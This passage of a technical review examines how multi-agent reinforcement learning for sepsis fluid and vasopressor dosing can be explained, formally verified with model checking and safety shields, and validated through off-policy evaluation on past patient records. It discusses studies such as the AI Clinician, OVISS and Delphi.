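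*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations of black boxes, though imperfect, can improve users' practical understanding, help clinicians and AI reach more accurate decisions together, and help clinicians justify those decisions. But *Data over dialogue* (2025) objects that these methods often have unclear aims and neglect whether a decision was justified, and concludes that they can't yet resolve the conflict between accuracy and readability.

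A compromise is to train a network, extract a surrogate decision tree from it, and deploy the tree. Chen and colleagues propose this for uses where safety and verification are critical, such as traffic signals. The tree then makes the system's decisions, so differences between the tree and the network no longer make the explanation false. Kazhdan and colleagues also suggest replacing only the most safety-critical agents, but the resulting mixed team is new and needs its own tests.

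For dosing, this middle course seems the best starting point. If the trees do as well as the networks in testing, there is little reason to deploy the networks. If the trees do much worse, they have left out something important, which is also a reason to distrust them as an explanation of the networks. The developer would then need better features, a different readable model, or a justification for using networks that nobody can fully describe.

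### Specifying what an explanation must deliver

Winikoff and colleagues designed their scoresheet to assess how well a system explains itself or to specify what its explanations should provide. It covers access to the system and its developers, the reliability of explanations, descriptions of the whole system, and answers about particular decisions. They applied it to six systems, but nobody else had used it yet. They left testing it as a specification to future work.

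The following table uses the scoresheet's headings to set requirements for the two-agent dosing example. The requirements are illustrative:

| Heading | Requirement for the dosing team |
|---|---|
| Basic information | Access to the code, training data, central critic, developers and an independent intensive-care specialist |
| Reliability | Joint fidelity, average loss, every disagreement in a critical state, and results with one and both agents replaced |
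| Whole system | How the agents divide treatment, how well they perform, and when clinicians should not use them |
| Particular decisions | Both doses, the level of confidence, and the range of readings over which the explanation holds |
| Concepts | Clinical measurements and the partner's dose, with no unnamed features |
| Questions | Why this pair, why not another, and what if the patient receives only one drug? |
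| Automation | Immediate answers at the bedside, with detailed logs for later investigations |

The original scoresheet rates reliability only as low or high and requires the steps that support the rating to be stated. One of the six systems was the 2022 method by Boggess and colleagues for explaining robot teams. Winikoff and colleagues considered its explanations reliable because they come directly from the component that controls the robots. This judgment is too generous. The method builds its answers from logged runs and chosen predicates, and its unfiltered answer about rescuing the victim omitted the second robot. A "high" rating should require test results as well as a direct connection to the policy.

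For a system with several components, Winikoff and colleagues prefer one annotated scoresheet but allow separate ones if it becomes too cluttered. The dosing agents should share a scoresheet, because with separate ones each agent could receive a high rating without anyone checking the combined dose.

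## Verifying safety properties and blocking unsafe actions

Model checking covers every state in a mathematical model of the environment, whereas fidelity scores and test runs cover only sampled states. It computes whether, or with what probability, a stated property holds. While the agents run, a shield can use the same kind of model to block actions that would break a safety rule. Most evidence on both methods comes from games and small simulated tasks. The main medical study checks a single policy in a model built from patient records.

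### Turning a rule into a property

To make a rule checkable, someone has to define its predicates and express how they should unfold over time. Researchers often use probabilistic computation tree logic, which has two basic operators for this. One is "eventually", the ◇ in the earlier questions about robot teams. The other is "until": "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, is true of a run if ψ happens at some point and φ holds at every step before that. Adding a probability turns either one into a requirement:

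$$P_{\le 0.01}(\Diamond\, \text{both high}), \qquad P_{\ge 0.8}(\lnot\, \text{both high} \;\,\mathcal{U}\;\, \text{survived})$$

The first requires that at most 1% of patients ever receive high doses of both drugs. The second requires that at least 80% survive without ever receiving them.

The guideline to give fluids before vasopressors can be written as "no vasopressor until fluids", using a variant of "until" called "weak until". Ordinary "until" requires that fluids are eventually given, so a run in which the patient needs neither treatment and gets neither would count as a violation. "Weak until" also accepts runs without fluids, as long as no vasopressor is ever given.

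### From a policy to a Markov chain

In a decision process, the next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, only chance is left. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them:

$$P^{\pi}(s,s') = P\big(s' \mid s, \pi(s)\big)$$

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, illustrates this with a model of four states. Two of them are survival and death, and the other two could be called "admission" and "still ill":

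| State | Treatment | Still ill next | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | A | 70% | 30% | – |
| Admission | B | 40% | – | 60% |
| Still ill | A | – | 80% | 20% |

Under the policy that always chooses treatment A, a patient who is still ill has a 0.8 chance of survival, so the chance at admission is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Choosing B at admission gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the chance of survival under any policy in this model is between 0.32 and 0.86. The chance of surviving without ever being "still ill", an "until" property, is 0.3 under treatment A.

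In larger models, patients can return to earlier states, so the model checker solves one equation for each state instead of working backwards:

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P^{\pi}(s,s')\, x_{s'}$$

Here x is the chance of eventual survival, with x = 1 for the survival state and x = 0 for death.

The answer is exact for the model, whereas a simulation of 1,000 patients would give 86% plus or minus about two points. But the model's probabilities are estimated from data. Suppose the 80% came from 50 patients, of whom 40 survived. The true rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%, which would put overall survival between 77% and 92%.

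### A verified sepsis policy

COOL-MC connects trained policies to a model checker called Storm. Gross applied it to a public sepsis benchmark built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. Of the benchmark's 717 states, 716 are groups of similar patient conditions and one is a starting point. The actions are the usual 25 dose combinations. The policy receives 47 features of the typical patient in a state, such as age, blood pressure and recent doses.

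Before checking a trained policy, Gross computed what any policy could achieve in the model:

| Outcome | Lowest possible probability | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without ever reaching severe organ dysfunction | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Severe organ dysfunction and high lactate at the same time | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| Low blood pressure at some point | 0.5274 | not given |

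These limits make a policy's results easier to judge. If 55% of patients had low blood pressure at some point, the result would be close to the minimum of about 53% possible under any policy in this model, even though it might look poor on its own. The labels also need careful interpretation, because "low blood pressure" here means the lowest quarter of values, not values below a threshold chosen by a clinician.

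Gross then trained a neural network in two stages. The network first learned to copy the best policy, which Storm had already computed. It then trained for another 25,000 simulated episodes, during which a shield replaced any action that was not optimal in the model with an optimal one.

To check the trained network, COOL-MC began at the starting state, asked the network for its action, added every state that could follow, and repeated this for each new state until no more appeared. The resulting chain still had 717 states, but only 35,045 transitions compared with the full model's 112,821. The probability of survival was 0.8751, the highest possible. This is limited evidence for the training method, because the model's own optimal actions guided both stages, and those actions would not be available in a model too large to solve.

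The chain also shows how the policy treats patients. About 22% survive without either drug, 54% receive maximum fluids with no vasopressor at some point, and 10% receive the maximum dose of both drugs at some point. A hospital that considered maximum doses of both drugs together dangerous could set a limit on the share of patients who receive them and check whether the policy met it.

Gross also examined which inputs the policy relied on. One test shuffled the values of a single feature and measured how much the chosen actions changed. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important feature in 93.4% of states. A second test removed one feature at a time and recomputed survival, which dropped most when this same feature was removed.

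Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Alternatively, the network may only have needed to tell 716 fixed states apart, and the previous dose was a convenient way to do it. Either strategy could fail with real patients, whose past doses and current condition may not be related as they are in the model. The survival figure alone did not reveal this problem.

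The study covers a single policy that sets both doses, rather than a team of agents, and its guarantees hold only for the model. That model groups different patients into each state and reflects treatment between 2001 and 2012. The benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice. The model's transition probabilities are estimated from patient records, although Gross contrasts the exact probabilities from model checking with statistical estimates from such records.

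### Checking a team

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends COOL-MC to agents that take turns. The method adds a state feature that records whose turn it is. A small program, the joint policy wrapper, reads this feature and passes the state to that agent's network. COOL-MC can then treat the team as a single policy and build a chain of only the states the team can reach.

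This can save a great deal of memory. In one simple game, a full model of every possible choice had about 100 million states with 23 agents and ran out of memory with 24. Gross's method could check more than 100 agents, although its running time rose steeply with the number of agents. The game was also unusually easy, since the chain for 100 agents had only 100 states. In a full battle between two Pokémon, where many outcomes are random, the method had not finished after 24 hours.

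Another game shows why a team needs safety properties beyond those of its individual agents. Three agents collected coins and could attack each other. Each agent's chance of being knocked out was at most 0.1%, but the probability of a collision was 36%, which a check limited to knockouts would have missed.

The two dosing agents choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the Markov chain for this case, which averages over all joint actions:

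$$P^{\pi}(s,s') = \sum_{a_1,\dots,a_N} \pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\cdots\pi_N(a_N \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a_1,\dots,a_N)$$

If each dosing agent gives a high dose half the time when blood pressure is low, all four combinations in the earlier dosing table are equally likely, so survival is (40 + 70 + 70 + 20) / 4 = 50%. If the agents took turns, the second could see the first one's choice and always do the opposite, which would raise survival to 70%. A turn-based check could therefore make the team look safer than it is. To avoid this, the second network should receive only the readings from before the first agent acted. Gross's method would need a further change, because it assumes each agent always takes its most likely action.

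Partial observation makes verification harder because the model must contain both the full state and a rule for what each agent sees. Gross expects this extension to be straightforward but tested only agents that saw the full state. If agents also remember past readings, the model must include their memories. An agent that uses three past readings, each with ten possible values, can have 1,000 different memories in the same state, and two such agents can have a million combinations of memories.

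The data needed to model what agents can see may not exist either. In *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a single policy chooses repairs for three bridges at once. Gross assumed that inspectors' ratings were always correct, because data on their errors are rarely available. The policy had a 3.5% probability of breaking the safety rule over 20 years, although 0% was possible, and its choices depended most on the condition of bridge 1. The model's probabilities were artificial, so these figures demonstrate the method but are weak evidence about real bridges.

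### Smaller models and extracted trees

When a model is too large to check, researchers can merge similar states. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) does this for a game in which three agents collect flags while avoiding cameras. The full game has about 820 million states, compared with about 15,000 for a single agent. The method merges states only if the same predicates are true in them and they can lead to the other groups of merged states with the same probabilities. The researchers prove that properties built from "eventually" and "until" hold in the smaller model exactly when they hold in the full one.

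The proof does not cover properties with a time limit, because one step in the small model can represent several steps in the full one. A rule such as "give antibiotics within three hours" may hold in the small model but not in the full one. During training, the researchers also used looser matching conditions, so that agents could finish their parts of a plan independently. These conditions do not generally preserve "until" properties that involve several agents, such as "no vasopressor until fluids".

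El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 high-level plans for the team and checked them with Storm. Only one met all the requirements, including a less than 15% chance that the cameras would catch agent 1. The agents then learned the detailed moves while a shield kept them to that plan.

People can also verify extracted trees by reading them, if the trees are small enough. Reading the three leaves of the fluid tree described earlier is enough to prove that it never gives high fluids while a vasopressor is running, and the proof needs no model of the patient. However, the vasopressor agent could start a high dose at the same moment that the fluid agent gives high fluids. Ruling that out requires checking both agents' trees together.

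A proof about a surrogate applies to the deployed system only if the surrogate replaces the original agents. If the fluid tree matches its network in 97.9% of states, the network could still break the rule in any of the other 2.1%, and Farooq and Iqbal's bound is too loose to rule that out. Gross's approach avoids this problem because it takes actions directly from the networks, but it depends on a model of the environment that may be wrong.

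### How a shield decides

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the chance of breaking the safety rule within h steps, assuming the agent takes the safest available actions afterwards:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; \text{risk}_{\min}(s', h-1)$$

The shield allows every action whose risk is no higher than a chosen threshold. In the four-state model, where death is the event to avoid, treatment A has a risk of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 at admission. Treatment B has a risk of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. A shield with a threshold of 0.2 would allow A and block B. With a threshold of 0.1, both would be too risky, and in that case the shield would allow only the safer one, A.

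Some shields replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it, while others remove unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that removes them beforehand. It computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training begins.

The threshold limits the risk of each action, but risk accumulates over a run. An agent that takes an avoidable 1% risk at each of twelve steps has about an 11% chance of an accident. In one test of the tool, agents trained with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% still had a few accidents. A hospital that wanted to limit a patient's total risk would also have to check the shielded team's whole Markov chain.

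### Shields for several agents

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) first tested a single central shield that checks the joint action and changes as few agents' actions as possible. The shield prevented every collision in four simulated mazes with two agents, but the researchers could not build one for more than two agents in these mazes.

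They therefore also tried several shields, each responsible for one area. In two navigation tasks with four agents, the agents collided 207 and 14,419 times over 20,000 training episodes without shields, and never with them. The area shields sometimes made the agents less efficient. On one map, the average reward was 38 with area shields, compared with 74 with the central shield. Dividing the work by area has no obvious equivalent in dosing, because both drugs act on the same patient.

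A central shield could prevent a harmful double dose by cancelling either drug. Both options change one agent's action, so the rule of changing as few actions as possible would not determine which drug to cancel. Clinicians would have to decide that in advance.

If each dosing agent has its own shield and they cannot communicate, the shields may be far too cautious. The fluid shield blocks a high dose of fluids because it would be harmful if the other agent gave a high dose of vasopressor. The vasopressor shield blocks a high dose of its drug for the same reason. The patient then gets neither drug and has a 40% chance of survival, although either drug alone would give a 70% chance.

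Adalat and colleagues solve this problem with "contracts", which are sets of promises that the agents' shields enforce. If the vasopressor shield always blocks high doses when blood pressure is low, the fluid shield can safely allow high fluids. A program finds the states from which every combination of allowed actions keeps all the promises, and rejects the contract if the starting state is not among them. During training, a bandit algorithm tries the approved contracts and favours those that earn the team more reward.

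In six simulated environments, contracts improved the reward in every environment where the researchers could also use ordinary separate shields. In three, no workable set of such shields existed for the chosen safety rule. In one of these three, agents hold doors open while a partner passes through, which is safe only if the partner can rely on them to stay.

The guarantee covers the whole set of shields, so it would no longer hold after the swap of agents described earlier. If a hospital replaced the vasopressor agent and its shield with a pair that did not guarantee the same behavior, the fluid shield would still allow high fluids. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) presents a method for teams in which the dependencies between agents form no loops. In such a team, the vasopressor agent could rely on a guarantee about the fluid agent's behavior,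 but the fluid agent could not also rely on one about the vasopressor agent's.

Shields also block more actions when information about the agent's state is incomplete. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) presents shields that allow an action only if it is safe in every state the agent might be in. If the readings fit both a patient who urgently needs fluids and one who already has too much, such a shield may block every dose, including zero.

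### When an agent relies on its shield

An agent that trains with a shield may not learn to avoid danger by itself. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned to play a version of Snake. When the researchers removed the shields, the agent trained without one outperformed all the agents trained with one, even those penalized 100 points for every blocked action. The researchers suggest that the penalty came too early, for moves that might lead to a crash rather than for the crash itself.

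*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also warns that if a shield is suddenly switched off, the agent will have come to rely on it too heavily. It recommends applying the shield less and less often during training, so that the agent experiences the consequences of its mistakes. This makes sense in a simulator but not with patients, because those mistakes could harm them.

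El Mqirmi and colleagues found no such dependence. Their shield blocked unsafe moves, keeping the agent in place and deducting a point. With the shield switched off after training, the team still met its safety requirements and did about as well as a team trained without one, which had reached an unsafe state in 61% of its training episodes. The studies used different games and kinds of shield, so it is unclear how often agents become dependent.

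Developers should check a team both with and without its shield. Gross's sepsis result is reassuring because the chain used the network's own choices and survival was still 0.8751. An explainer should also log both the dose each agent proposed and the dose the patient would receive, because a rule extracted only from the final doses could make an agent look cautious when the caution came from the shield.

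### Explaining why a shield intervened

A shield can be as hard to understand as the agent it restrains, because it is often a huge table of states and allowed actions. Rieder and colleagues explain a shield's decisions with three kinds of tree:

1. The first sorts the current state into one of four categories. In a "safe" state every action is acceptable, in a "critical" state only some are, in a "dangerous" state none are, and in an "unsafe" state the agent has already broken the rule.
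2. The second covers states like the current one and shows which actions the shield allows there.
3. The third shows what could happen after a blocked action, even if the agent takes the safest actions from then on.

In one example, a car is four metres from an obstacle and the shield blocks it from keeping its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the obstacle is between three and ten metres away. The second allows only braking because the distance is less than five metres. The third shows that if the car keeps its speed, it will be two metres from the obstacle at the next step and unable to stop in time.

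In the largest highway test, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the first tree in the new method had 57 and the second had 45 on average. The reduction was much smaller in one aircraft-taxiing test, where a single tree had 37 nodes and the first tree alone had 33.

Rieder and colleagues built the first tree to classify every state correctly, so it avoids the usual mismatch between a surrogate and the policy it imitates. However, it explains only the shield, not why the agent chose the blocked action. They tested the method on single agents and measured the size of the trees, not whether people understood them. For a dosing team, the trees would also need the partner's dose as a predicate. Otherwise, a clinician might learn that the shield had blocked a vasopressor but not that a high fluid dose was the reason.

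*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of safety decisions with people. Its policy graph shows the estimated risk in each group of states and marks whether an action came from the agent's normal policy or from a separate safety policy. In a study with 270 participants, people who saw this graph answered 77% of questions about protected agents correctly, compared with 74% for those who saw an ordinary policy graph and 69% for those who saw only the estimated values for particular moments. However, xSRL's graphs predicted the protected agents' actions correctly only about a third of the time, so a good score in the study does not necessarily mean that people understood the agents.

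## Validating a treatment policy on past patients' records

A policy that passes every check in a model could still fail real patients. Hospitals can't start by trying it on patients, because a bad policy could kill them. Developers therefore begin with off-policy evaluation, which uses the records of patients treated by clinicians to estimate how well the new policy would have done.

Most of the medical evidence here comes from past records and concerns a single policy. The work on several agents consists of mathematics and experiments on toy problems.

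### Reweighting past patients

The most direct method looks for patients who happened to receive the treatment that the new policy would have chosen. These patients count for more if clinicians seldom chose that treatment. Each patient's importance weight is a product over time steps:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here π is the probability that the new policy gives the recorded treatment, and b is the probability that clinicians give it. Researchers estimate b from the records.

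Suppose a policy always gives fluids alone to patients with low blood pressure, and the records cover 100 such patients. If clinicians gave fluids alone to one patient in five, each of those 20 patients has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the other 80 have a weight of 0. If 14 of the 20 survived, the policy's estimated survival rate is 5 × 14 / 100 = 70%.

Chance can distort this estimate. If 25 patients happened to get fluids alone and 17 survived, the same calculation would give 85%. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight, 125, instead of the number of patients, and gives 68%. Its estimates are slightly biased but usually vary much less, and the main sepsis studies below use it.

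With separate agents, the weight is also a product over agents:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})}{b_i(a_{i,t} \mid s_t)}$$

Here o is what agent i observes. This version assumes that clinicians chose each drug independently, given the patient's state. If they didn't, the denominator must be the probability of the whole drug combination.

Suppose the two dosing agents always pick one dose each, so a patient's weight falls to zero at the first mismatch. Over ten steps, each agent matches the recorded dose half the time, independently of the other agent and of earlier steps:

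| Who matches at all ten steps | Chance per patient | Expected among 17,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid agent | 1 in 1,024 | 17 |
| Vasopressor agent | 1 in 1,024 | 17 |
| Both agents | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.016 |

Researchers would need records from about 17 million patients to expect 17 whose treatment matches both agents throughout. Matches may coincide in practice, because clinicians and both agents often give nothing to patients who are doing well. But even if both agents matched the clinicians at 40% of steps, only about two of the 17,000 patients would match throughout.

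Clinicians chose the vasopressor doses for the 17 patients whose fluid doses matched the fluid agent's, so these patients' outcomes suggest how the fluid agent might do with a human partner, not with the vasopressor agent.

This problem gets worse with more steps and more agents. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) reports that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients* (2020) describes the same growth in variance with the number of agents. A single policy that sets both doses would have the same difficulty, since it also has to match the recorded doses of both drugs.

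### Attempts to get more from the data

*Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Rebello, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives each part of an action its own weight and share of the reward, estimates the value of each part separately, and adds the results. For dosing, this would replace an almost empty sample with two samples of about 17.

The method is unbiased if the parts don't interact. In a one-step toy problem with two choices, the researchers added a bonus, β, earned only by making both choices together. The estimate was accurate when β was 0, but its bias grew rapidly as β moved away from 0. In the earlier dosing table, β would be 20 − 70 − 70 + 40 = −80, so the estimate could be badly biased. Survival also has no obvious division into a fluid part and a vasopressor part. Rebello and colleagues suggest treating interacting parts as one, but this brings back the original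 shortage of matches.

*A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation in Two-sided Markets* (2022) summarises each agent's neighbours by their average state and action. That may suit a large group of similar agents, but the average of a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose is meaningless.

Other estimators don't need exact matches. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimates because their biases and variances differ. Besides weighted importance sampling, it uses three other methods: running the policy in a patient model learned from the records, learning the policy's action values directly, and combining those values with importance weights. These three can produce an estimate for a pair of doses that clinicians almost never gave, but only by extrapolating from other patients.

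### How many patients an estimate rests on

The effective sample size shows how far a few patients dominate an estimate:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four patients give an effective sample size of 4 if their weights are equal, but 1.06 if their weights are 97, 1, 1 and 1.

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, show how misleading estimated values can be without this check. They used records of 11,482 sepsis patients, with the usual 25 dose combinations, and tested each policy on 2,297 of the patients. Survival scored 100 and death −100. The clinicians averaged 71.6, or about 86% survival. A policy trained with deep Q-learning had an estimated value of 89.3, but an effective sample size of only 1.7. Choosing doses at random had the highest estimated value, 97.9, or about 99% survival,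 with an effective sample size of 1.6.

Random dosing can get an estimate close to 100 even though it doesn't cure sepsis, because most patients in the records survived. When one or two patients determine the result, they are usually survivors. The mortality estimates for the multi-organ sepsis team described earlier would be much easier to judge alongside effective sample sizes.

### What the records leave out

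A large effective sample doesn't help if clinicians responded to something the records don't contain. Suppose 100 patients have identical readings, but half of them look much more ill to the doctor at the bedside. A drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in both halves, and doctors give it mainly to those who look ill. The numbers are made up:

| | Look well | Look ill | All |
|---|---|---|---|
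| **Drug** | 9 of 10 survive | 20 of 40 survive | 58% |
| **No drug** | 32 of 40 survive | 4 of 10 survive | 72% |

The drug helps everyone, but hidden confounding makes it appear to lower survival by 14 points. Collecting more records of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

The result also depends on how researchers group patients into states and divide doses into levels. The number of patient groups varies widely between studies. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* uses 200, compared with 716 in the benchmark that Gross verified. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) tests dose grids from 5 × 5 to 14 × 14, or 25 to 196 combinations. A finer grid describes treatment more accurately but makes exact matches rarer.

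The way a policy represents doses can also change its advice. When Tang and colleagues trained a policy on pairs of doses, it almost never recommended more than 500 mL of fluids in four hours. Their additive version, trained on the same records, recommended such doses more often, as clinicians did.

Long time steps can blur cause and effect. If a patient's blood pressure falls at one o'clock, a doctor gives a vasopressor at two, and the pressure recovers by three, a four-hour average may show normal pressure and a high dose. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), which uses sepsis as its main example, warns that the choice of summary statistic can affect the quality of the learned policy.

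### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is the best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from patient records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a single policy to set fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. They developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The policy's estimated value in the test data was 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave, and mortality was lowest when the clinicians' doses matched its recommendations.

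Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre involved in the project, announced that the AI Clinician had matched or beaten the doctor's decision 98% of the time. The system had not treated any patients, so this figure was an estimate, not an observed success rate.

The link between matching doses and low mortality is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the test data, vasopressor doses were close to the recommendation 58% of the time, but patients received the drug only 17% of the time. So at least 41% of the time, the dose was close to the recommendation and the clinician gave no vasopressor. Patients who don't need a vasopressor are generally less ill, which could explain much of the lower mortality when doses matched.

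Another problem, which Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged, is that the policy used some laboratory results before clinicians would have had them. They called for prospective trials. In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the doses suggested for individual patients and questioned the claim of optimal treatment. The developers later published a more detailed account of their methods.

Later work gives reason to doubt the size of the claimed benefit. In *Delphi* (2026), Tao, Qin and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician on the original US database. With 750 patient groups, it scored 0.94 by weighted importance sampling, but −0.84 when they capped the largest weights. With 100 groups, the two scores were 0.91 and 0.82. Because the 750-group estimate changes sign when researchers limit the influence of a few patients, it can't support a claim of better survival.

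### When to start vasopressin

The largest recent study of this kind, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), covers only when to start vasopressin. Norepinephrine is the usual first vasopressor in septic shock, and doctors may add vasopressin as a second, but there is little trial evidence on when to add it. The researchers trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They had records from 14,453 patients at 232 US hospitals, and used 3,608 patients for training and the rest for validation.

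In the three outside datasets, the policy would have given vasopressin to more patients than clinicians did (87% versus 31%), and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. When clinicians acted as the policy recommended, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

This evidence is more convincing than a single off-policy score because the researchers used data from several hospitals, analyzed it with two methods, and tested for confounding. In one test, they checked whether following the policy was associated with dying in an odd- rather than even-numbered time block, which the policy shouldn't affect. They found no association.

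However, the mortality association lost statistical significance after any one of three design changes, which were using two-hour steps, weighting every part of the reward equally, or lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. Hidden confounding also remains plausible. The study's E-value is 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both following the policy and survival by risk ratios of about 1.46. By the same formula, risk ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to make the association statistically insignificant. A doctor's impression of how ill a patient is could easily have an effect that large.

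Outside specialists were also cautious. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in mortality. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* argues that the severity of shock matters more than arbitrary time limits. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, Natalie Achamallah points out that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use requires randomised trials.

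### Staying close to what clinicians do

A readable policy can make validation easier if it stays close to existing practice. Matsson and colleagues fit decision trees to predict what clinicians will do, a method called behaviour cloning. Each leaf groups similar patients and shows how often they received each treatment. The simplest new policy gives every patient the most common treatment in their leaf.

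Suppose 60% of the patients at a leaf received low fluids, 30% moderate fluids and 10% high fluids. A policy that always gives low fluids would match 60% of them. One that chooses between the two most common doses, in the same proportions as clinicians, could use data from 90%. In the sepsis test, allowing more choices made the estimates far more reliable:

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
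|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| Two most common, in proportion | 74.6 | 278 |
| Three most common, in proportion | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best average outcome among the three | 85.3 | 7 |

The fourth policy's gain over clinicians is fewer than two extra survivors per 100 patients. This modest gain could still come from hidden confounding, but the estimate uses a reasonable amount of data. The last row shows that the advantage quickly disappears when the policy starts choosing treatments by their apparent results.

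Readable trees also let clinicians look for confounding by examining a leaf and asking why similar patients received different doses. If the reason is missing from the records, the estimate for that leaf isn't trustworthy. However, this approach can't discover a good treatment that clinicians rarely use.

For a team, the tree should predict the whole combination of treatments. Suppose clinicians gave neither drug to 10% of patients at a leaf, fluids alone to 35%, a vasopressor alone to 35% and both to 20%. They gave each drug to 55% of patients, so two agents cloned separately would each give their drug to everyone at the leaf. Every patient would then receive both drugs, which clinicians gave to only 20% and which is the harmful combination in the earlier dosing table.

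### Delphi: rules combined with a neural network

Delphi tries to go further than copying clinicians while keeping its reasoning readable. It is a single policy for fluids and vasopressors, and it works in stages:

1. It sorts readings into categories such as "low" or "high" and groups them by organ system.
2. It assigns the patient to one of six types of organ failure. Each type has a graph, learned from past records, of how the readings appear to affect each other. Delphi adjusts the strength of the links for each patient.
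3. One neural network summarises the graph, and another estimates the value of each treatment.
4. A set of rules adds support for particular treatments, and Delphi combines this support with the estimated values to choose one.
5. A language model writes an explanation from the readings, values and rules.

Each rule applies to a patient to some degree. For the rule "if blood pressure is low and lactate is high, give a medium dose of vasopressor", a patient might match the first condition to degree 0.9 and the second to degree 0.7. If the rule has a learned weight of 0.8, its support for this patient is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504.

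Some of Delphi's rules come from clinical guidelines, and others come from an earlier neural network. An explanation that cites one of the latter may only restate that network's output. Because Delphi weighs its rules against the network's estimates, the rules don't block unsafe actions as reliably as a shield would.

The off-policy results are mixed. Tao and colleagues tested Delphi on 4,189 past patient trajectories and reported a score of 1.47 by weighted importance sampling, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative. But when they averaged over 100 random resamples of the data, Delphi's score fell to 0.78, below the 0.87 for one version of the AI Clinician. The drop suggests that a few patients strongly influenced the original score, but the paper doesn't report the effective sample size, which would help confirm this. Scores also depended heavily on how patients were grouped into states.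 When the researchers gave a competing method six patient groups instead of 100 or 750, one of its scores rose from about 0.7 to 3.02.

Eight intensive-care physicians also rated treatment decisions for 50 past patients. On a seven-point scale, they rated Delphi's decisions 5.01 for safety and the original clinicians' decisions 4.54. The comparison was meant to be blinded, but the physicians spent 12.1 seconds on each of Delphi's suggestions and 4.2 seconds on each human decision. This difference suggests that only Delphi's suggestions came with written explanations, in which case the physicians could probably tell them apart. Their objections may be more useful than their ratings, because the most common reason for rejecting Delphi's advice, at 30%, was that it left out key factors, which is also how hidden confounding arises.

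### Effectiveness and safety can diverge

A single score can hide a policy's effect on safety. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) built simulated patients from clinical data and measured safety separately. For sepsis, it used the SOFA score, which rises from 0 to 24 as organs fail, and measured safety as the share of time that blood lactate stayed below a set limit.

They compared policies that acted at fixed intervals with policies that chose when to act next. For policies trained on groups of similar patients, flexible timing slightly improved the average SOFA score, from 7.23 to 7.16, but cut the time in the safe range from 91.5% to 88.4%. Both differences are small compared with the variation between the 70 test patients, and the researchers trained each policy only once.

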